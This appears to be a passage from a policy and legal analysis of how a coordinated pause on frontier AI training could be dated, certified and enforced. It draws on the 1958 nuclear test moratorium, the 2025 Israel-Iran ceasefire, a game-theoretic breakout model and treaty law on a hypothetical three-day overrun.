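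The most workable arrangement for American companies is probably to embed a team from METR or a similar group at each one, with auditors testing the records and cloud companies supplying timestamps. One lead evaluator would combine the findings and sign the certificate. This arrangement would not satisfy the Chinese government, which would see Americans vouching for Americans, and it would have to fit into whatever inspections the two governments arranged.

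### Does anyone verify the agreement with Trump?

The White House accord provides for outside auditors but does not give them the power to certify that the six companies have kept it. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes much of the text, the auditors assess controls meant to monitor models "during training and deployment" and report to an independent committee of each company's board.

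The accord's chain of checks therefore ends inside each company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain what the committee would do.

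The auditors could still become useful later, because they will have to learn how each company monitors training and the accord allows for its provisions to become law. If Congress or the companies wanted a certified pause, they could extend the auditors' contracts to cover when training stops and require them to report to people beyond the companies' boards. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but didn't sign, so the accord doesn't cover two of the cloud companies whose records a certifier would want.

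### How competition and securities law affect a declared date

American companies that agree on a day to stop training are rivals agreeing to limit output, which competition law exists to prevent. The narrow waiver Amodei has suggested for safety talks might not cover everything a shared date requires. To choose a fair date, A and B would want to know how close each other's runs were to completion, which is sensitive commercial information.

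A certifier could collect the schedules and pass on only what each side needed to know, but using an intermediary doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue, but private plaintiffs can still sue for triple damages. Any antitrust exemption should therefore cover the shared date and the exchange of records as well as the decision to pause. Without one, company lawyers will prefer truly unilateral pauses, with no coordination of start dates.

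Securities law gives some weight to a company's self-declared date. Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November. If a company's registration document for a share offering contains a materially false statement, investors can recover losses even if the mistake was innocent. For that reason Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes that Anthropic did move something. For later statements, such as the November essay, investors generally must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

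They must also prove that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. But the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the delay. A large false claim about a pause might well be material. B's three-day overrun probably wouldn't be, and no shareholder would sue over it. A rival government, however, might care about it a lot.

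Securities law protects predictions more than statements of fact. A listed company that says it expects to start training in January, and includes suitable warnings, is hard to hold liable if the date changes, but it would not have that protection for a claim that all covered training ended at 11:40 on 1 March. A pause agreement could therefore require each listed developer to report its operational stop to the Securities and Exchange Commission within a few days after it happens, including the date and hour. The Commission wouldn't check the time in advance, but the executives who signed the filing would have a personal reason to ask their engineers whether it was right.

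## How an uncertain start date changes the incentive to comply

Executives and officials decide whether to stop training partly by guessing what their rivals will do and how a certifier will later judge their own conduct. An uncertain start date makes both guesses harder. As a result, even a developer that wants the pause may train for longer than it promised.

### Why a willing developer might overrun

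Suppose A and B have agreed to pause training in March, on a date that the certifier will confirm later. Training is lawful until the pause starts, so B gains from every extra day. B could plan to finish its model by the start date if it knew the date, but if the pause might start on either 1 March or 20 March, B does best to add chips immediately and skip some safety tests so that it has a usable model by 1 March. It can then keep improving the model until the certifier declares that the pause has begun. Backdating the cut-off would remove much of the reward for this extra training, but B would still learn from the run.

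B may also be reluctant to stop first, even if it prefers a joint pause to a race. Let g be what B gains by stopping if A stops too, l what it loses by stopping if A trains on, and p the probability, in B's judgement, that A is stopping. B does better by stopping only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l.

If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, pausing is worthwhile for B only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that A will pause too (author's arithmetic). A vague date makes B less sure, since A might keep its chips running only because it reads the date differently. A is making the same calculation about B.

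Penalties deter cheating only if developers can reliably avoid them by complying, but an honest developer can also look like a cheat. In the earlier example, the certifier couldn't rule out an overrun even if B stopped before noon, as it said. If A's government responds as though B cheated, B has given up further training and is still treated like a developer that didn't stop on time.

The last problem is that the pause's end date is uncertain too. In the first example, the six months could end on 1 September or 15 December. A developer that counted from March would resume in September in good faith, but its rival would regard this as a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to prohibited training. Finke considers fixed terms very easy to verify but warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final months preparing to train again. A rival that expected the pause to last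 until December would see those preparations three and a half months earlier than it expected, and might start its own.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

Several of these problems arose when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union stopped first, at the end of March. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), this put Washington under great political pressure, but the Americans and British kept testing for another seven months. *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (Sobolev, 1958) relayed the Soviet government's complaint that the United States alone had set off some fifty bombs in that time.

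American officials doubted that Moscow had given up much. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting* records that in October Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the Soviet announcement "phony". His brother Allen, who ran the CIA, thought the Soviet testers had probably been ready to continue all along.

On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He said his negotiators would be ready by 31 October, which gave everyone ten weeks' notice.

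All three countries used the time to test. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* lists 37 American tests between 12 September and 30 October, about three every four days (author's arithmetic). Almost half were safety tests. Another bomb, Adams, hung armed beneath a balloon over Nevada throughout 31 October. Its crew lowered and disarmed it shortly after midnight, when it was already morning in Geneva. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing, carried out nine tests in about two weeks from 30 September.

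The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain suspended their tests. Time reported that the suspension would last a year if the Soviet Union set off nothing that Western instruments could detect and kept negotiating towards an inspection system. Moscow rejected the offer that day, objecting that a year was just long enough to analyse the last tests and prepare new ones. It also claimed the right to match, one for one, every American and British test since 31 March. The Wilson Center's *Cable from the Chinese Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1958) suggests that this was a serious negotiating position, since Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had privately told the Chinese ambassador days earlier that Moscow might accept a five-year halt on the same condition.

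Washington therefore dated the pause from October and Moscow from March. The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1958). Under the American start date, these tests broke the condition of the offer almost at once, while under the Soviet one they were a small part of the testing Moscow was still entitled to.

On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet tests had released the United States from any obligation. He said the United States would still continue its suspension "for the time being" and hoped the Soviet Union would stop too, but he would have to reconsider if it did not do so shortly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) explains that he was waiting to see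 whether the Soviet Union carried out many more tests or only a few. The Soviet Union then did no testing for almost three years.

A government could respond to a doubtful start of an AI pause as Eisenhower did. If B's chips kept running past the deadline, A's government could announce that it no longer felt bound, keep its own companies' training paused anyway, and watch B for another week. Eisenhower had fairly little to lose by waiting because the United States was ahead. Allen Dulles had estimated that the Soviet Union would need more than 80 further tests to equal the American total. A government whose leading company was a few weeks behind B would find it harder to wait.

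The end of the moratorium was also unclear. The one-year American suspension was due to end on 31 October 1959, but Time reported that Eisenhower extended it by two months while talks were in recess. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said that it would expire on 31 December, after which the United States would be free to test but would announce its intention first. It held back until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The one-year suspension had lasted nearly three years, and for more than half of that time the United States had no declared commitment to refrain from testing.

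The 1958 moratorium is good evidence that announcing a start date encourages a rush to test beforehand, although the American laboratories had already been asking for an unprecedented number of tests. It is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody can tell who has stopped, because both governments knew about the November tests and disagreed over whether they were justified. Small underground explosions would have been a closer parallel to hidden training. Scientists from both sides estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look like a five-kiloton underground test, so a country that had stopped testing could have come under suspicion several times a month.

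### The first hours of the 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran

The ceasefire that ended twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 had several possible starting times within one day. President Trump announced it on the evening of 23 June in Washington. The War Zone's *Israel-Iran Ceasefire Is Now In Effect (Updated)* reports that he said it would begin in about six hours, after both countries had completed their "in progress, final missions". Iran was to stop first and Israel twelve hours later. Fortune (2025) noted that neither country immediately confirmed this.

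At 4:16 a.m. in Tehran, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that there was no ceasefire agreement. According to The Times of Israel, he added that Iran did not intend to continue fighting if Israel stopped by 4 a.m., sixteen minutes before he wrote. *Statement by the Prime Minister of Israel*, issued by his office, gives 7:00 a.m. in Israel as the start of the ceasefire. It describes a heavy Israeli attack on Tehran at 3:00 and an Iranian barrage shortly before 7:00 that killed four people in Beersheba. At about 8:00, according to Jewish Insider (2025), Trump posted that the ceasefire was "now in effect".

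The Prime Minister's Office also accused Iran of firing one missile at 7:06 and two more at 10:25. Israel then destroyed a radar near Tehran. Whether these acts came before or after the start depends on whose clock applies:

| Source of the start | Time in Israel | Missile at 7:06 | Israel's later strike on the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araghchi's conditional offer | 3:30 | After the start | After the start |
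| Trump's plan of the night before | About 7:00 for Iran, 19:00 for Israel | After Iran's start | Before Israel's start |
| Israeli government | 7:00 | After the start | After the start, but in response to the missiles |
| Trump's morning post | About 8:00 | Before the start | After the start |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Iran's military denied firing. Trump said both countries had violated the ceasefire, but suggested that Iran might have fired by mistake. Israel refrained from further attacks after he called its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, according to Ynet's *PM's Office confirms after call*.

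Israel could time each missile to the minute, but the conflicting announcements still left room to argue about what counted as a violation. These reports don't establish that confusion over the time caused anyone to fire, and the ceasefire survived the day, partly because Trump could put pressure on Israel from outside. In a pause between the United States and China, the American president would be one of the parties, and no outsider would have similar influence over both.

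### Gan's model of a pause between two powers

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to think about how long a government can safely wait before it responds to a suspected breakout, which neither case shows. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Knowledge that spreads from the leader at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and the follower's own research accounts for the rest.

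If the leader halts and the follower doesn't, the time the follower needs to catch up is approximately

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that spreading knowledge closes each month, and u is the ratio of that borrowed progress to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Borrowing slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

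During the pause both countries stop research that makes AI more capable, but they continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A country that breaks out in the second year starts from the same frozen models as one that breaks out on the first day, but has far more chips. Its rival has less time to notice and respond, although the visible gap between their models hasn't changed.

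Each government then chooses whether to comply or advance in secret. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors make an average of m findings a month and the rival has w months to respond, the probability of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a breakout, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

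Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In the main example, that pays for at most 0.0556 findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Would both governments pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
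| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile for the governments at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in only 4.4 months, so at the main example's costs an agreement could not work even on the first day.

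These dates illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, but chose the values of cooperation, breakout and racing himself. When he uses the much higher risk of catastrophe that the scenario implies, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The shrinking catch-up time also depends on both countries still adding chips, so an agreement that halted chip production would largely remove the problem.

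Gan's model assumes that both countries stop together on a day they both know, so it does not cover an uncertain start. If certifying that day took 120 days, the time the MIRI draft allows for its chip register, about 15 of the 18.9 months would remain when the certificate arrived (author's arithmetic).

His equations also suggest why the leader would be reluctant to stop first. If the follower kept training until the certificate arrived, it would close a little over two-fifths of the gap in those 120 days (author's arithmetic). The leader would still be ahead, but by much less time.

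An uncertain start could also slow the response to a breakout. Inspectors might find an unfamiliar model in the tenth month, and its developer might say it was finished before the pause. The governments might then spend a month arguing about whether that was true. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in responding moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

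### Four remedies and their costs

Ordering every developer to stop at the same stated hour best reassures one that is afraid to stop first, especially if inspectors are already at its rival's data centres. But announcing the hour in advance encourages developers to rush through training before it, as the nuclear powers rushed through tests before the 1958 testing moratorium. Negotiators could cut the notice to a few days, but then fewer inspectors would be in place.

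A short grace period would protect honest developers that overran because of a failed shutdown or a misread clock. However, if developers could train freely for 48 hours after the deadline, all of them would, and the end of the grace period would become the real start. B's cluster could do about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time (author's arithmetic). A better rule would excuse a late stop only if the developer reported it within the 48 hours and returned to its last checkpoint from before the deadline. B would then gain nothing from the extra training. Inspectors would have to confirm that it had deleted the later checkpoints, and they could miss hidden copies.

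Negotiators could also stage the start by size of data centre, with the largest stopping on the first day and smaller ones over the following weeks. Inspectors could then concentrate on the sites where an hour of training matters most. But developers could move work to the smaller sites that were still running, and a country with more of its chips in small sites would gain an advantage. The parties could also dispute the start date of each stage.

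If the pause were counted from certification, it would end on the same day for everyone and run its full term under a certificate. But this would penalise whoever stopped early, like A in the first example, and reward a developer that delayed the inspectors. If certification took 120 days, at Gan's growth rate both countries would have nearly 60 per cent more computing power when the pause ended than if it had finished on schedule (author's arithmetic).

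Drafters could instead write the last day into the agreement as a calendar date, so that nobody could move it by delaying an inspection. But slow certification would then shorten the certified part of the pause. If a pause ran from 1 March to 1 September and certification took 120 days, only 64 days would remain after the certificate (author's arithmetic).

For a pause of six months or more, the best combination is probably a single stated starting hour, a grace period that covers only reported mistakes, and a fixed last day. Staging the inspections is more useful than staging the duty to stop, so every data centre could stop at the same hour and inspectors could visit the largest ones first.

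## How a dispute over the start date would be decided

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, from noon UTC on 1 March. Under a separate clause, inspectors will certify the start. B, a Chinese company, began a run on 5,000 H100-equivalents at noon on 26 February and ended it at noon on 4 March. On 15 June the inspectors sign a certificate recording that B trained until 4 March. The United States complains of a three-day overrun. China replies that the pause did not bind anyone until the inspectors had certified it, so B could lawfully have trained until June.

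At half their top speed, B's chips did about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP before the start and the same amount after it (author's arithmetic). Each half is below the limit, but the whole run is 28 per cent above it. To win, the United States must therefore show both that the pause bound China on 1 March and that training done before that day counts towards the limit.

### Did the pause bind China on 1 March?

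The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the general rules on when a state is responsible for breaking an obligation. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts cite them regularly. The law of treaties, rather than the articles, determines whether an obligation was in force for a state at a given time.

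A tribunal would apply Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. China's best argument is that the negotiators must have included the certification clause for a reason. Neither government trusted the other, so each would have wanted proof that its rival had stopped before it took on the obligation.

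The United States would answer that, under China's reading, the words "from noon on 1 March" would have no effect. That reading would also let both countries train for another fifteen weeks, and a developer could postpone its own obligation by delaying the inspectors.

B's behaviour might help the American case. Article 31 lets a tribunal consider how the parties have applied a treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. B stopped fifteen weeks before China says it had to. If Chinese officials ordered the stop and cited the agreement, China would have trouble explaining why they did so that early. If B stopped because its training run had finished, the date would be weak evidence of how China understood the agreement.

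The English and Chinese texts could also differ, for example on whether the pause "begins" or "takes effect" on 1 March. Under Article 33, both texts would carry equal authority unless the agreement named one that prevails. If ordinary interpretation didn't resolve the difference, the tribunal would look for the meaning that best reconciled the two texts.

On this wording, the United States has the better case. If the text had read "the pause begins when the inspectors confirm that training has stopped", China would win under article 13 of the Commission's articles. An act is a breach under that article only if the obligation bound the state at the time.

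In the 1850s, an umpire applied the same principle to cases in which British authorities had seized American slave ships and freed the people on board. He held Britain responsible for the earlier seizures, because he considered the slave trade still lawful at the time, but not for those made after "all civilized nations" had prohibited it.

Article 13 also implies that a state that has broken an obligation remains responsible after the obligation expires. China would dislike this, because if the United States is right about 1 March, its complaint remains valid after the pause ends.

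### Three days of training as a continuing breach

The rest would be fairly simple if the agreement banned all training from noon on 1 March. Starting B's run in February would have been lawful, but under article 14 the run would be a continuing breach lasting exactly three days.

Merely keeping the chips powered and the job loaded after noon would probably be lawful too, unless the agreement prohibited it. In a case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) distinguished preparing a wrongful act from committing it. Czechoslovakia spent almost a year building works to divert the river, but the Court found that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia diverted it.

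A breach doesn't continue just because its effects do. B might still be using the model in August, but the unlawful training ended on 4 March. The United States could object to the model itself only if the agreement also banned keeping or using it.

The length of a breach can affect the remedy, as in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between France and New Zealand. Two French agents had taken part in sinking a Greenpeace ship, and France promised New Zealand to keep them on a Pacific island for three years. It took them home early and didn't send them back. The arbitrators called this a continuing breach and treated its duration as relevant to reparation. They also decided that the three years had ended on schedule, so France didn't have to return the agents to serve the remaining time. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't owe three extra days at the end of the pause unless the agreement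 required them.

China has another possible defence because B is a company, not part of the government. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to conduct prohibited runs and not to permit them. According to the Commission's commentary, a duty to prevent something usually requires reasonable efforts, not guaranteed success. China could therefore argue that it ordered B to stop and B disobeyed. But this would be hard to reconcile with its main argument, since a government that thought it had no obligation until June would have had little reason to give the order.

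### Does FLOP spent before the start count?

The agreement in this dispute limits the total FLOP in a training run, and no single training step exceeds that limit. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers breaches made up of many acts. Such a breach occurs once enough acts have accumulated, and it then dates back to the first of them. The Commission had genocide and apartheid in mind, so lawyers would be applying the article to a FLOP limit by analogy.

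If February's training counts, B passed 10^24 FLOP at about 04:20 on 3 March (author's arithmetic). The breach would date back only to noon on 1 March. Under the commentary, when an obligation begins partway through a series of acts, the state is responsible only from the first act after that point.

China would rely on the same passage, under which the obligation must bind a state throughout the period in which it commits the acts that make up the breach. B did only 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP while the obligation was in force, less than two-thirds of the limit. To reach the limit, the United States would have to add earlier training that was lawful when B did it. The commentary allows a court to use earlier acts as background or as evidence of intent, but China could fairly argue that adding them to the total goes much further.

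The best American argument is that the limit applies to a run, and there was only one run. On this argument, China is responsible for letting B continue on 3 March, when the run had already reached its permitted size, but not for what B did in February.

The commentary on article 13 describes a close parallel in treaties that require states to try accused people without undue delay. Time a prisoner spent in jail before such a treaty took effect can help show that the delay was undue, even though the prisoner can't claim compensation for that time.

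The American argument seems stronger because the limit is meant to restrict how capable a model becomes, and computation done in February adds as much to its capability as computation done in March. But a tribunal could reasonably disagree.

The question wouldn't always arise. If the MIRI draft's definitions counted B's half-trained model as an existing model, the lower post-training limit would apply, and B would have passed it about 11 hours after the start. With its full cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, B would have done 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the three days after the start, so China would lose whether or not February counted (author's arithmetic).

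### What a certificate could be in law

The inspectors' certificate records their finding that B stopped on 4 March, but they signed it on 15 June. A clause stating only that inspectors "shall certify the start" doesn't settle which date matters or whether anyone may challenge their finding.

Calling a certificate "conclusive" may not settle a dispute over the start date. The UK Supreme Court (2023) interpreted a shop lease under which the landlord certified the tenant's service charge each year. The certificate was "conclusive" unless it contained "manifest or mathematical error or fraud". When the tenant, Blacks, refused to pay, the landlord argued that the certificate settled what Blacks owed. Blacks argued that it could contest the charge before paying.

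The case note *Between Scylla and Charybdis in Contractual Interpretation* labels these positions "pay now, argue never" and "argue now, pay later". The court chose "pay now, argue later", which neither side had proposed. Rowan's *An Inconclusive Account* (2023) explains that four of the five judges held that the certificate was conclusive about the sum Blacks had to pay but not about whether Blacks owed the money, so Blacks could seek repayment afterwards. Lord Briggs dissented, objecting that a court can't "simply … make up a solution of its own" (quoted in Stephenson Harwood's *When conclusive isn't quite conclusive*).

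An English ruling on a shop lease doesn't bind the United States or China, but a similar rule, "stop now, argue later", would suit a pause. Developers would have to act on the certificate immediately, and a government that disagreed with it could challenge it while they complied. The comparison is imperfect because a landlord can repay money, but nobody can give a developer back the weeks its chips stood idle. However, if a developer trained during the dispute, it would keep what its staff had learned even if it later had to delete the model.

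The legal effect of the certificate also determines who has to prove what. Suppose China adds a factual defence, that B was only testing its model after noon on 1 March:

| Effect of the certificate | What the tribunal does with China's defence | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | Refuses to hear it, unless the agreement allows an exception such as fraud | China, which must prove the exception |
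| Presumed correct until disproved | Hears it, but assumes at the outset that B was training | China, which must prove that B was only testing |
| Mere evidence | Weighs the certificate along with logs, power readings and testimony | The United States, which must prove that B was training |

If the certificate were only evidence, the United States would have the burden of proof while China held most of the records. International courts make some allowance for this. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ accepted that a state may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence when the other side has exclusive control of the territory where the events took place. So if China withheld B's logs, an American lawyer could ask the tribunal to draw conclusions from electricity readings.

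For a pause, the certificate should probably be presumed correct unless proven wrong. If it were conclusive, an honest mistake by the inspectors could not be corrected. If it were only evidence, the two governments could argue over every finding from the beginning.

None of these options addresses China's main argument, which is about what the agreement means. Inspectors who can read job logs have no special skill in interpreting treaties, so the certificate should cover only the facts.

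### Where the governments could take the dispute

The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure. The United States would notify China, the Director-General and the Executive Council of its concern. China would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, though the draft doesn't specify whether the five days run from the notice or the acknowledgement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows ten days for a similar reply. They think even five may prove too long.

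If China's answer didn't satisfy the United States, the Executive Council would take up the dispute. It could ask its technical body to collect documents, hold closed meetings of experts and recommend a solution. If it found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require China to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. But the Council acts by consensus, so China would have to accept that it had broken the agreement. The draft sets no deadline for the Council and provides for no court or arbitrator if its members can't agree.

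Outside arbitrators would decide the dispute if both governments consented, either in the agreement or after the dispute arose. Arbitration can be slow. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, France and New Zealand agreed the terms of the arbitration in February 1989 and received the award in April 1990, nine months after the agents' three-year term had ended.

Arbitrators can work much faster when they are ready in advance. At the Olympic Games, a panel from the Court of Arbitration for Sport normally decides within 24 hours of receiving an application. A pause agreement could name three arbitrators before the pause starts and give them ten days to rule.

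The ICJ also needs both states' consent to hear a case. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that 75 states have consented in advance by declaring that they accept the court's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that do the same. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* shows that the United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its acceptance, and that China has no declaration in force.

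The two governments could accept the Court's jurisdiction in the pause agreement itself. China might refuse, since it joined the Vienna Convention with a reservation rejecting Article 66, which sends some disputes to the Court and others to conciliation.

A declaration doesn't guarantee quick access either. Since 2023 Canada has required six months' written notice before another state can bring a case against it under its declaration, so a six-month pause would be over before such a case could begin. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) calls Canada's changes an effective withdrawal.

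The ICJ can act quickly in an emergency, but states don't always obey. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. The Court gave its final judgment in June 2001.

The table compares these procedures with what B's full cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could do in the same time at 50 per cent utilisation (author's arithmetic).

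| Procedure | Time | Training the cluster could do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, acknowledgement | 36 hours | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| MIRI draft, clarification | 5 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| *Rainbow Warrior*, from the agreement to arbitrate to the award | 14 months | Four 100-day runs |
| *LaGrand*, from application to final judgment | Almost 28 months | Eight 100-day runs |

B had already stopped by the time the United States complained, so a slow ruling would do limited harm in this dispute. If B were still training, only the MIRI timetable or a panel chosen in advance would produce a ruling in time to limit the harm.

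### When a breach lets the other side suspend the pause

While the dispute was unresolved, the United States might want to let its own companies resume training. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a government can suspend or terminate a treaty in response to a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so an overrun of three days could qualify. A tribunal might still hesitate to let a government abandon a whole agreement over one run 28 per cent above the limit.

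If only the United States and China had joined the agreement, either could respond to a material breach by suspending all or part of it. In a treaty with more members, there are three possibilities:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the offender or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
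- Any other party can suspend it for itself if one state's breach radically changes everyone's position.

That third rule fits a pause well, since one country's secret progress could make every other country's restraint pointless.

Article 65 requires written notice with reasons, then a wait of at least three months except in cases of "special urgency". If the United States gave notice on 15 June, it would have to wait until 15 September, two weeks after the end of a six-month pause that began on 1 March.

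If China objected to the notice, the governments would have to seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, either could normally request conciliation under Article 66, but China's reservation would probably rule that out. If conciliation did go ahead, it could take four months to appoint the conciliators and another year for them to report, and their report would not be binding.

The United States would certainly plead urgency. It might also argue that the three-month wait doesn't apply to it, because it never ratified the Convention. Article 65 also allows a state that hasn't given notice to do so when another party accuses it of a violation, so the United States could let its companies resume first and give its reasons when China complained. But it shouldn't stay silent for long, because under Article 45 a state that learns of a breach but behaves as if the treaty continues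 can lose the right to suspend it on that ground.

Even while the treaty is suspended, Article 72 requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct its return to operation. American companies could resume training, but removing the inspectors' sealed power meters might violate this rule.

The bigger risk is being wrong about the date. If a tribunal later decided that the pause began with the certificate on 15 June, B's March training would have been lawful, and any American training above the limit after that day would be the violation.

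Negotiators can replace these rules with milder ones, because a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. For a short overrun, making B delete the later checkpoints would be better than letting A train for an equal time, which would add to the training the pause is meant to prevent.

### Contracts and pledges between companies

If A and B agreed as companies to pause, A would have to rely on contract law. It could sue B over the three days or, if the contract provided for it, go to arbitration.

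Arbitration is attractive for companies in different countries because the United States, China and about 170 other states belong to a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with few exceptions. One exception is public policy, so a court might refuse to enforce an award if the pause itself broke competition law.

A would also struggle to show how much money it lost because B trained for three extra days. The contract could set a daily sum in advance, as long as it wasn't so high that a court would treat it as a penalty. The contract could also require B to delete any checkpoints saved after the start date, which would probably matter more to A. If the parties chose English law and called the certificate "conclusive", the Blacks ruling would be directly relevant.

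A public pledge is much weaker than a contract. No rival gave Anthropic anything in return for delaying its next pretraining run until January, so OpenAI couldn't sue for breach of contract if the run began in December.

Someone who had reasonably relied on the promise and lost money might have a claim, though it would be hard to prove. Investors could sue if the company had misled them, and regulators could act if it had deceived customers. But those cases would be about misleading statements, and a court would be more likely to award money or impose a fine than to order the company to stop training. Most pledges are also too vague to settle a dispute over hours or days. OpenAI never published the first day of its summer pause, so an outsider couldn't show that the pause had started late.

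### Clauses that would prevent most disputes

Five short clauses would have settled most of the argument about B before it began. In plain words, they could read:

1. "The pause begins at 12:00 Coordinated Universal Time on 1 March. It binds every party from that moment, whether or not anyone has certified it."
2. "Every training run that this agreement covers stops at that hour, including runs already in progress. Training done earlier counts towards every limit."
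3. "The Director-General signs the certificate within 30 days, or the deputy does so if the post is vacant. No government can block it."
4. "The certificate is presumed correct about when each developer stopped. A party that disagrees has 14 days to challenge it before the arbitrators named in the annex. That party must prove the certificate wrong and must comply in the meantime. The certificate does not decide what this agreement means."
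5. "If there is no certificate by 31 March, the pause still counts from 1 March. A party whose own sites have passed inspection may then suspend it on 48 hours' notice, until the certificate arrives."

The first clause defeats China's claim that the pause began in June, and the second settles whether February's training counts. The fifth would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because a government that distrusts its rival will want to see a certificate before it accepts any obligation, and this clause requires it to stop training first. In return, it can quickly resume training if the certificate is never issued. Only a party that has passed inspection can do this, because otherwise a government could keep the inspectors out and then cite the missing certificate as its reason to resume.
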